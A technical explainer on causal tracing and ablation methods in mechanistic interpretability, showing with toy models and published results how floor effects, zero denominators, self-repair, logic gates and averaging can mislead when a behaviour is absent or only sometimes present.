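# Causal tracing and mean ablation when a model behaviour is absent or only sometimes present

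## What causal tracing and mean ablation measure

Causal tracing and mean ablation are methods for finding the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations. In causal tracing, a researcher damages the network's input until the behaviour disappears, then restores one piece of the undamaged computation and checks whether the behaviour returns. In mean ablation, the researcher leaves the input unchanged, replaces one piece of the computation with its average value, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Researchers developed both methods on behaviours that a model shows almost every time.

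Many behaviours are less regular, appearing for some prompts and not for others. Suppose a language model names the right city for most famous buildings but a false city for some, and a researcher wants to know which components make the difference. The behaviour here is the false answer, which can be measured in the model's output. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) reports a causal analysis of a similar problem. It attributes one kind of false factual answer mainly to early layers that process the subject of the question, and another mainly to late layers just before the answer. Whether findings like these identify what separates false answers from true ones depends on what the methods compare.

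The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises the list at every token position, and the numbers computed in the process are called activations. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the numbers at each position separately. Finally, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer or a direction in activation space. Patching means replacing a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run.

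### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. GPT-2 XL is an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. One prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the expected next token is "Seattle". The procedure runs the model three times.

In the clean run, the researchers feed in the original prompt and save every activation. In the corrupted run, they feed in the same prompt but add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The model then has less information about which landmark the sentence concerns and will probably give a wrong answer. The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the researchers restore the activation at one token and one layer to its value in the clean run. The model computes everything after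 that point as usual. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, the restored activation held information that matters for the answer.

Write P(clean), P(corrupted) and P(restored) for the probability of "Seattle" in the three runs. The total effect is the damage that the noise does:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

The indirect effect of a component is the amount that restoring this one component brings back:

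indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) still uses these definitions, applying the same three runs and the same subtraction to a model that handles speech as well as text.

Meng and colleagues averaged both quantities over 1,000 factual statements. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points, with the mean probability of the correct token falling from 27.0% in the clean run to about 8.5% in the corrupted one. The surprise was how much of this came back from the middle layers at the last token of the subject, long before the model has to produce an answer. At layer 15 the average indirect effect there was 8.7 points, a little under half of the total. (An appendix puts the restored probability at layer 15 at 15.0%, which would make the indirect effect about 6.5 points. That is close to the 6.6 points in the main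 text for MLP layers alone, so the appendix may have the wrong figure.)

The indirect effects of all components do not add up to the total effect, because they overlap. For example, restoring the last activation at the last token trivially brings back the whole prediction, since only the readout comes after it. To separate MLP layers from attention, Meng and colleagues had to restore ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer did almost nothing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, later found that restoring a window of layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. We can therefore learn little about any one layer from the effect of restoring a window.

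All 1,000 statements were facts that GPT-2 XL got right. The researchers had the model complete fact templates, always taking its most probable next token, kept the texts in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word, and drew 1,000 of these at random. When they repeated the experiment on two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they dropped the prompts where those models would have predicted a different word. The averages therefore describe successful recall and give no direct evidence about facts the model gets wrong.

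The corruption also has to be strong. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, and repeated each prompt with ten different draws. With much weaker noise, the total effect was so small that they could hardly detect the indirect effects. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum"). In the same model, noise gave a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect, on what they call tentative evidence, that noise pushes the network into states unlike any that ordinary text produces, and they recommend swapping where the prompts allow it.

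### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

In an ablation, the researcher starts from an intact run and overwrites a component's activation with a less informative value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input from that set. A newer variant, optimal ablation, uses a constant that the researcher trains to disturb the model's output as little as possible.

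Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a component's usual average as a constant term. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave this as the likely reason their zero ablation results were noisy, and they used mean ablation instead. Mean ablation inserts the average activation once, whereas resample ablation inserts real activations one at a time and averages their effects on the output, a difference that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*. If a component only ever takes the values +1 and −1, equally often, its mean is 0, a value the rest of the network has never received from it. Resampling avoids this problem, but its results vary with the activations drawn, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation to reduce that noise.

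The result of a mean ablation depends heavily on the reference set, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. This erases whatever varies among the sentences, such as which name a head passes on, and preserves whatever is constant, such as that it passes on a name at all. If they had averaged over the IOI prompts themselves, the repetition of one name would have been constant, and the ablation would have preserved information needed for the task. A mean ablation therefore tests for the information that varies within its reference set. If only some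 prompts in the set show the behaviour, the average may represent neither the prompts that show it nor those that don't.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to test a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they proposed as the explanation of the behaviour. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. To test a circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and checks how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour, a property that the field calls faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, write it as a ratio:

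faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the chosen measure of the behaviour, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit scores the same as the full model, and 0 means it scores no better than the empty model. Wang and colleagues used the plain difference between the circuit's score and the model's, and other definitions exist. In all the usual versions, m is an average over prompts, so a circuit can match the average without matching the model on each prompt. For this reason, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that a circuit should reproduce the model's errors as well as its successes.

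### Restoration and removal

Causal tracing is a form of restoration. The researcher patches activations from a run with the behaviour into a run without it, to see which ones bring the behaviour back. Ablation is a form of removal. The researcher replaces activations in a run with the behaviour, to see which replacements break the behaviour. The literature often calls restoration and removal denoising and noising, respectively. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that restoration tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and removal tests whether it is necessary to keep it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the models that score responses during training, uses the same pairing.

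Restoring a component in a corrupted run and removing it from a clean run can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy network. In one arrangement, component C feeds the output and is active only if both A and B are. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, while removing either A or B from the clean run breaks the behaviour. In the other, C is active if either A or B is. Restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but removing A alone does nothing, because B still activates C. A researcher who only restores or only removes components will miss some in one of these arrangements. Real models contain both arrangements. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name when the usual heads are removed. When McGrath and colleagues ablated certain middle layers in a 7-billion-parameter model,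 later layers made up for roughly 70% of the loss.

In causal tracing, a component is "sufficient" only in combination with everything else that the corrupted run still contains, including the processing of grammar and context that the corruption didn't affect. Restoring a late component can also bring back the behaviour even if that component did little of the computation that produces it, because in the clean run it had already received the results of every earlier computation.

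McGrath and colleagues use "total effect" for the full change in the output after ablating a single component. In causal tracing, the same term refers to the effect of corrupting the input, before intervening on any component, so total effects from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured effects in probability. Wang and colleagues mainly used the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a rival answer, such as "Mary" minus "John". The formulas for the total and indirect effects are the same, with the logit difference replacing P. Many studies also divide the indirect effect by the total effect, so that 1 means full recovery.

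Probability and logit difference can rank components differently. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5% but a probability of 15% to about 57%. The same contribution can therefore look negligible or decisive depending on what the rest of the network has already done. Probability also depends on every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose that in a corrupted run "Mary" has 10%, "John" 30% and all other tokens together 60%. Restoring component A adds 1 to the logits of both names, which raises "Mary" to about 16%. Restoring component B only lowers the logit of "John" by 1, which raises "Mary" to about 12%. A has the larger effect on the probability of "Mary", but it leaves the logit difference unchanged, while B increases it by 1. Logit difference is therefore the better measure for studying how the model chooses between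 the names.

Zhang and Nanda saw this kind of reversal in GPT-2 XL. When they used noise as the corruption, MLP layers at the last subject token had 1.74 times the effect of those at the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but only 0.77 times the effect measured by logit difference. The finding that facts pass mainly through the last subject token therefore depends partly on the choice of measure. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference, partly because probability cannot fall below zero and so can hide suppressors, components whose activity makes the behaviour less likely. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that answer's logit and can look like a recovery. Researchers can catch this mistake by looking at the two logits separately.

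### The assumption that the methods share

All of these procedures assume that the behaviour occurs in the clean run and is lost, or much reduced, in the other. For restoration, the clean run must contain whatever produces the behaviour, and the corrupted run must lack it. If the two runs give the same output, the total effect is zero and there is no lost behaviour for a component to restore.

Mueller and colleagues write that for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful, the model "generally should be able to perform the task well", and that it should also do well on the altered prompts that supply the replacement activations. They mostly follow this rule themselves. GPT-2 small gets 92% of their IOI prompts right and 6% of a set of simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and they include it in their comparison of circuit methods only for IOI. In the part of the benchmark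 that looks for single concepts inside the network, they discard every example on which the model gets either the original or an altered prompt wrong, and they mention explaining failures as a possible extension. Zhang and Nanda do not filter this way, and GPT-2 XL was right on only 49.0% of the factual prompts they used.

The researcher studying the false answers about buildings cannot discard the failures, because she wants to explain them. She can set up a comparison in three ways, but each makes the assumption harder to justify.

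A researcher can compare prompts on which the model succeeds with prompts on which it fails. This is possible even for IOI, the standard example of a reliable behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other on 99.3% of prompts, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, so it failed on about a fifth of the prompts. However, successful and failed prompts also differ in their names, objects and wording, and patching from one to another transfers those differences along with the one that explains the failure.

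She can compare models by giving the same prompt to one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The prompt is then constant, but the activations come from different weights, so the same activation values may not have the same effect in both models.

Or she can compare samples from one prompt, since a chatbot usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. In the experiment of Wang and colleagues, the correct name had a mean probability of 49%, so a model that almost always prefers "Mary" to "John" would produce the correct name in only about half of the samples. Two samples can therefore differ in the behaviour, but their activations are identical until the first token that differs between them. Patching activations from one sample into the other before that token changes nothing.

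## What the arithmetic shows when the behaviour is absent

Causal tracing and mean ablation can fail on an absent behaviour even in a model simple enough to write on one line. Suppose a model has two components, a drive D that promotes the behaviour and a suppressor S that works against it, and the probability of the behaviour is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(D − S − 3))

This formula, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If the model chooses between only two answers, D − S − 3 is the logit difference between the answer that counts as the behaviour and the other answer. The constant −3 makes the behaviour unlikely when both components are inactive. We assume for now that D and S each depend only on the input, so changing one does not change the other.

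In the present case, D = 6 and S = 0, which gives a logit difference of +3 and a probability of 0.953. In the untriggered case, D = 0 and S = 0 because nothing in the prompt activates either component. In the suppressed case, D = 6 and S = 6, so D is as active as in the present case but S cancels it. Both absent cases have a logit difference of −3 and a probability of 0.047. The researcher studying false answers about buildings could encounter both if the model never retrieves the false city on one prompt but retrieves and then suppresses it on another.

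The table gives the logit difference after each intervention, with the probability in brackets. Ablating a component sets it to 0, which is also its mean over untriggered cases.

| Intervention | Untriggered case | Suppressed case |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 (0.047) | −3 (0.047) |
| Ablate D | −3 (0.047) | −9 (0.0001) |
| Ablate S | −3 (0.047) | +3 (0.953) |
| Patch D from the present case | +3 (0.953) | −3 (0.047) |
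| Patch S from the present case | −3 (0.047) | +3 (0.953) |

### Floor effects

Ablating D lowers the logit difference by 6 in both the present and suppressed cases, but the probability falls by about 90 percentage points in the present case and by less than 5 in the suppressed case. D contributes the same amount in both cases, which differ only in their starting logit difference. A probability cannot fall by more than its current value, so no ablation in an absent case can lower it much, however important the component is. Because of this floor effect, a researcher could easily mistake the small change for no change in a noisy experiment.

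Measures that only record whether the behaviour occurred are worse still, since the behaviour is absent both before and after the ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against them in exploratory work because they hide any contribution that doesn't cross the threshold. Log probability has no floor, so ablating D in the suppressed case lowers it from about −3 to −9. But it flattens near a probability of 1, so the same ablation in the present case lowers it by only 3.

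Ablation can still raise a low probability, as ablating S does in the suppressed case. Ablation is therefore a good way to find suppressors when the behaviour is absent, but a poor way to find anything that promotes it.

The floor need not be zero. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested a circuit that the language model Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was roughly 33%, which is what guessing among three sports would give. When they used resample ablation, it was 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. A model that names the right sport a third of the time is therefore already at the floor for mean ablation but above it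 for resample ablation.

### Nulls from identical activations

Patching from the present case distinguishes the two absent cases. Patching D produces the behaviour in the untriggered case, and patching S produces it in the suppressed case. Patching D into the suppressed case changes nothing, because D is 6 in both runs. A researcher who tried only D would conclude that it plays no part in this prompt, even though it is fully active.

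Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that encode that the answer should be a country, since these activate the same way on both prompts.

Miller and colleagues show the same problem in a tiny transformer whose workings are known. A compiler produced its weights from a short program that calculates, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only the positions of the tokens. The program needs these, so zero ablation of the connection breaks it. But the positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation, which replaces them with those from another input, has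 no effect. A component can thus be essential to a behaviour and still have no effect under one form of ablation. Miller and colleagues also tested three search algorithms based on resample ablation, which recovered the true circuit fully only when it was defined to exclude this connection.

### A total effect of zero

When Zhang and Nanda measure logit differences, they always divide the indirect effect by the total effect. This works well if the present case is the clean run and the untriggered case is the corrupted run. The total effect is 6 and restoring D recovers all 6, so D scores 1.

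Suppose instead that the researcher uses the suppressed case as the clean run, to trace what happens in it. She adds noise to the words that D and S both read, and both fall to 0. The logit difference is 6 − 6 − 3 = −3 before the noise and 0 − 0 − 3 = −3 after it, so the total effect is zero. If she then restores D alone, the logit difference becomes 6 − 0 − 3 = +3 and the probability rises from 0.047 to 0.953. The indirect effect of D is therefore 0.906, close to the maximum of 1. If she restores S alone, the logit difference falls to 0 − 6 − 3 = −9.

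Indirect effects can therefore be nonzero even when the total effect is zero. The normalised score for D would be 6 divided by 0, which is undefined, and switching from probabilities to logits doesn't help because the total effect is zero in both.

Causal tracing takes its terms from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the intermediate variables (mediators) through which a cause affects an outcome. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats any component of a language model as a possible mediator.

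D and S are opposing mediators. The input acts through both in opposite directions, and the two effects cancel. Similarly, an exercise programme could leave someone's weight unchanged because it burns energy but also increases appetite. The unchanged weight would not show that exercise has no effect on energy use or appetite.

In logits, the indirect effects of D and S are +6 and −6, which add up to the total effect of zero. In probability, they are +0.905 and −0.047, which do not add up to zero. The survey's formula for the indirect effect also runs in the opposite direction from causal tracing, starting from the normal run and changing one mediator. In the suppressed case, setting D to 0 lowers the probability by 0.047, and setting S to 0 raises it by 0.905. So in probability, restoration makes D look important and removal makes S look important. In logits, both components have an effect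 of size 6 in either direction.

The same noise also has a total effect of zero in the untriggered case, where D and S were already 0, but there restoring either component does nothing. Restoring the components individually therefore distinguishes the two absent cases, even though their total effects are the same. A researcher who first screened her prompts for a large total effect would discard both cases before running these restorations.

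### Small denominators and faithfulness scores

In practice, the total effect is more likely to be close to zero than exactly zero. This can be more misleading, because the division then gives a score instead of being undefined. Suppose the noise leaves S at 0.1 instead of 0. The corrupted logit difference is −3.1, the total effect is 0.1, and restoring D adds 6, so D scores 6,000%. If the noise instead leaves D at 0.1 and S at 0, the total effect is −0.1 and restoring D adds 5.9, so D scores −5,900%. D plays the same role in both calculations, but a trivial difference in how well the noise worked reverses the sign of its score.

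Miller and colleagues report scores of this size from a real model. They studied the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for the IOI task. They measured faithfulness as

logit difference recovered = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%

The denominator is the full model's logit difference on the prompt. It is close to zero when the model gives the two names nearly equal logits and the behaviour is therefore almost absent. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on several single prompts.

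Small denominators are by far the most likely explanation for those outliers. A score of 10,000% means that the circuit's logit difference is 100 times the model's. The circuit's could be 3 and the model's 0.03, whereas a model difference of 3 would require a circuit difference of 300, or odds of more than 10^130 to 1 in favour of one name. Prompts where the model's difference is close to zero probably exist, since GPT-2 small occasionally prefers the wrong name and should be nearly undecided on some other prompts. But Miller and colleagues do not report the model's logit difference on the outlying prompts, so this is an inference.

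The outliers also affect averages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing, and reported that their circuit recovered 87%. When Miller and colleagues divided for each prompt first and then averaged, the result was substantially higher. In a made-up example with two prompts, the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.04, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 99%. The separate scores are 75% and 2,500%, which average about 1,288%, so neither summary describes either prompt well.

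Small denominators do not explain all of Miller and colleagues' results. The denominator, the full model's logit difference on a prompt, does not depend on the ablation method, so differences between methods must come from the numerator. Scores were much higher when Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole attention heads. In the version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median was well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Even with a fixed method, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few extreme values cannot produce. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

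### Incomplete mechanisms and logic gates

An intervention on D may have no visible effect in an absent case for several reasons. The model may have no mechanism for the behaviour. It may have one that the prompt doesn't trigger, or one that the prompt triggers but something else blocks. Or the prompt may activate only part of a mechanism that needs all of its parts.

Suppose that D is an AND gate, equal to 6 if two earlier components, A and B, are both active and 0 otherwise. If a prompt activates A but not B, D is 0 and the behaviour is absent. Patching in B's activation from a prompt where the behaviour is present restores it. Patching A does nothing because A is already active, and ablating A does nothing because D is already 0, so A appears irrelevant even though D requires it. If the prompt activates neither A nor B, patching either one alone fails, and the researcher has to patch both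 together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples to try.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit of this kind that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the head's output has no effect, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", but restoring the neuron's output brings back the whole behaviour. A researcher who only restores outputs will therefore find the neuron and miss the head. Removing components while the model runs on the intact prompt would reveal the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words.

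With an OR gate, where either A or B is enough, restoration finds both but removal misses both. When a behaviour is absent, the floor effect makes removal nearly useless for finding what promotes it, so the researcher has to rely on restoration, which misses AND gates.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, the ADDER gate, where each input adds its own amount to the sum. They argue that removal fully recovers AND and ADDER gates but only partly recovers OR gates, while restoration fully recovers OR and ADDER gates but only partly recovers AND gates.

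The components a search recovers can depend on the order in which it tests them. An algorithm might remove one component at a time and make each removal permanent if the behaviour survives. At an OR gate with inputs A and B, removing A first changes nothing, so the algorithm discards it. Removing B then breaks the behaviour, so the algorithm keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Chen and colleagues ran three search methods with 30 random seeds each, and the circuits found by removal alone differed from one another more than those found by combining both directions.

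Their combined method assigns a connection to an AND gate if only removal detects it, an OR gate if only restoration does, and an ADDER gate if both do. They checked these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Cutting one connection of an AND gate changed the output about as much as cutting two. Cutting one connection of an OR gate had little effect, and cutting two connections of an ADDER gate had a much larger effect than cutting one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

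The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If removal returns many more, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. The combined circuits were no more faithful than those found by removal alone, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

Whether two components count as an AND gate can also depend on the measure. In a prompt with D = 0 and S = 6, nothing triggers the behaviour and S opposes it, so the logit difference is −9. Patching either D or S from the present case raises it to −3, and patching both raises it to +3. In logits this is an ADDER gate, with each component contributing 6. In probability, each patch alone adds less than 5 points and the two together add 95, which looks like an AND gate even though the model only adds the two contributions.

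### Self-repair

The arithmetic so far assumes that changing one component leaves the others unchanged. In real networks, later components depend on the outputs of earlier ones, and some compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair the Hydra effect. It can produce a null result even when the behaviour is present and the ablated component normally produces it.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured its direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information. Part of the reason was that a later attention layer increased its contribution.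 The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down but did so less once the ablated layer no longer raised it. McGrath and colleagues warn against taking a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant, and suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

A reaction of this kind can also hide D in the suppressed case. The example so far assumed that S reads only the input. If S is instead 6 because it copies D, ablating D also sets S to 0, and the logit difference stays at exactly −3. Restoring D in a corrupted run can likewise raise S, which cancels D again. Neither experiment then shows an effect in logits or in probability. To see D's contribution, the researcher has to change D while holding S fixed, for example with path patching, which sends the patched value to only one chosen later component and the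 old value to everything else.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several families of models after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete on average but varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

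Some of the repair comes from layer normalisation, in which a transformer divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head's output tends to make the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left. In one head of a small model, on the tokens where the head contributed most, the activations shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and always with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation might account for 30% of self-repair, but they treat the number as rough. They had to cap the share for each token between 0 and 100% because dividing by the head's direct effect "often creates extreme values", which is another case of the small-denominator problem.

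They also argue that self-repair does less harm to circuit research than it might seem. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide whether a component matters, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. Borderline components may still be misclassified, and on a narrow set of prompts the repair may be complete. The argument is strongest when the original effect is large. When the behaviour is absent and the effect is measured by probability, D's effect is under 5 points before any repair begins.

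### What better measures and pairs can fix

Zhang and Nanda, and Heimersheim and Nanda, both recommend logit differences and paired prompts, which remove some of these failures. Logit differences have no floor, so ablating D has the same measured effect of −6 in the suppressed case as in the present case. In the untriggered case the measured effect is still zero, which is correct because D contributes nothing there.

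Pairing an absent case with a present one, rather than with a corrupted version of itself, also gives a usable denominator, because the total effect between the present case and either absent case is 6. If the researcher patches each component in turn, D scores 100% in the untriggered case and S scores 100% in the suppressed case, and both diagnoses are correct. She needs a behaviour that can be measured as a choice between known answers, or on some other graded scale, and a present case that otherwise closely matches the absent one.

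She still has to check the two logits separately to catch false recoveries. If a patch only damages the model and halves the suppressed case's logit difference from −3 to −1.5, it scores 25% without restoring D or removing S.

If the two prompts in a pair differ in both D and S by the same amount, the total effect is zero in logits too, and the researcher has to read the indirect effects without dividing them by it. Single patches still miss AND gates, single ablations still miss OR gates, and self-repair can weaken or hide an effect in any unit.

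A successful patch also does not show that the prompt could have triggered the mechanism. Patching D = 6 into the untriggered case shows that the later part of the model responds to D, but the researcher supplied the 6 herself. If the model never shows the behaviour, she has no case with the behaviour present from which to take that value. She could use activations from another model, but these may activate a pathway that is normally dormant. If she has a case where the behaviour is present but every single-component patch fails, producing the behaviour where it is absent may still require patching two or more components at once.

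## What averages hide when only some prompts show the behaviour

The examples so far covered one prompt at a time, but researchers usually report an average over many. Suppose restoring a component has an indirect effect of 0.5 in 20% of prompts and no effect in the rest. Its average effect is 0.1, the same as that of a component with an effect of 0.1 in every prompt.

Dilution can change which components look important. A component with an effect of 0.15 in every prompt would rank above the one with an effect of 0.5 in a fifth of them. Yet if that fifth contains the false answers about buildings, the researcher is looking for the lower-ranked component. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel. A component with an effect of +0.5 in 20% of prompts and −0.125 in the rest has an average effect of zero.

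A significance test doesn't reveal that only some prompts show an effect. Suppose the effect is 0.5 on 20 prompts and zero on another 80. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the standard error of the average is 0.02. This puts the average five standard errors from zero, which looks like a solid result, although no single prompt has an effect near 0.1. Plotting the effect for each prompt would show the two groups.

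### A sole cause with no average effect

Including prompts that don't show the behaviour only shrinks a component's average effect. But if the replacement activations also come from a mixture of prompts, the average effect can disappear or have the wrong sign, even if the component is the only cause of the behaviour.

Suppose a component's activation is 10 in prompts with the behaviour and 0 in the others, and the behaviour occurs whenever the activation exceeds 5. Suppose also that the model always gives its most probable answer, so its answer to a given prompt doesn't vary between samples.

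If 20% of the prompts show the behaviour, the mean activation is 2. Mean ablation sets the component to 2 on every prompt, which switches the behaviour off everywhere. If 60% show the behaviour, the mean is 6, and mean ablation switches it on everywhere. The component then looks like a suppressor, because ablating it makes the behaviour more common, even though the model is the same in both cases. The effect reverses just above 50%. Mean ablation lowers the rate by 50 percentage points when exactly half of the prompts show the behaviour, and raises it by 49 when 51% do.

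Suppose 20% of the prompts show the behaviour. Resample ablation from the same set gives each prompt a 20% chance of receiving a value of 10, so the expected rate after the ablation is still 20%. Ablating the only cause of the behaviour therefore has an average effect of zero, whatever proportion of the prompts show it.

The table gives the effects in percentage points, for all prompts together and for the two groups separately.

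| Ablation | Prompts with the behaviour | Average effect | Effect in present cases | Effect in absent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | −20 | −100 | 0 |
| Mean | 60% | +40 | 0 | +100 |
| Resample | 20% | 0 | −80 | +20 |
| Resample | 60% | 0 | −40 | +60 |

We can identify the cause by measuring the effects separately for prompts that show the behaviour and prompts that don't. Before ablation, the rate is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. After any of the four ablations, both groups have the same rate, so the component accounts for the whole 100-point gap.

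The effects still cancel if the researcher switches to logit differences. Suppose the logit difference is the activation minus 5. With 20% present cases, mean ablation makes it −3 on every prompt, which is 8 lower in the present cases and 2 higher in the absent ones. Weighted by group size, the changes are −1.6 and +1.6. The same happens for any component whose effect on the output is linear, if the researcher averages the activation and the effect over the same prompts. Experiments on the IOI task avoid this because researchers score each prompt by its own correct name, so losing the information about the name lowers the score on every prompt. When researchers measure whether a behaviour is present, there is no such correct answer for each prompt.

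In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) measure the gap between two conditions directly. They gave the language model Pythia-410M strings of 200 letters, with either 50 or 150 Bs and the rest Cs, and defined the gap as the change between the two counts in the model's logit difference between two answer words, neither of them correct. Zero-ablating sets of 1 to 12 attention heads, chosen separately for each of four ways of ordering the letters, removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the gap. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2% to 7%.

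A random control is especially important when prompts are grouped by whether the behaviour occurs. The behaviour's rate then starts at 100% in the present cases and 0% in the absent cases, so any change in either rate narrows the gap. Damage that flips a few borderline prompts will therefore narrow it even if the damaged component has nothing to do with the difference between the groups.

Zero ablation can also eliminate the difference between the two groups by removing something they share. If the behaviour needed a second component whose activation is 10 on every prompt, setting that component to zero would stop the behaviour on the prompts that show it and change nothing on the others. The component would look like the cause of the difference, although its activation is the same in both groups. Mean and resample ablation would leave it at 10 and correctly show no effect.

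Li and colleagues guard against such false positives with another test. They replace the selected heads' outputs with their average from the opposite condition and check how close the model's output comes to what that condition produces. A component that is the same in both conditions fails this test. They report the score for each direction as well as the average, because the average can hide a weak score in one direction. In the ordering where one head was enough, patching it reproduced the gap to within 0.2% in one direction and to within about 5% in the other, judging by the average of the two.

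### What the reference set removes

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the reference set, the replacement value and the measure of the output among the choices that researchers often leave implicit. In the example, averaging over the whole mixture gives a replacement value of 2 or 6, depending on how many present cases the researcher collected. She can avoid this by averaging over only one group.

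The mean over the absent cases is 0. Inserting it stops the behaviour in every present case and changes nothing in the absent ones, however many there are of each. This removes what the present cases have and the absent ones lack, which is usually what the researcher wants to find. The mean over the present cases is 10. Inserting it changes nothing in the present cases and produces the behaviour in all the absent ones, so it works as restoration with an averaged activation. If the researcher inserts it only in present cases, she tests what varies among them and misses whatever they have in common.

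The mean over absent cases can still be a mixture if the behaviour is absent for different reasons. In the earlier model, the logit difference is D − S − 3, where D is a drive and S is a suppressor. Suppose half of the absent cases are untriggered, with D and S both at 0, and half are suppressed, with both at 6, so each component has a mean of 3. In the present case, where D is 6 and S is 0, replacing either component with its mean lowers the logit difference from +3 to 0 and the probability of the behaviour from 95% to 50%. Both components look like partial causes in general, although only one of them explains each absent case. The researcher would have to separate the two kinds of absence before averaging.

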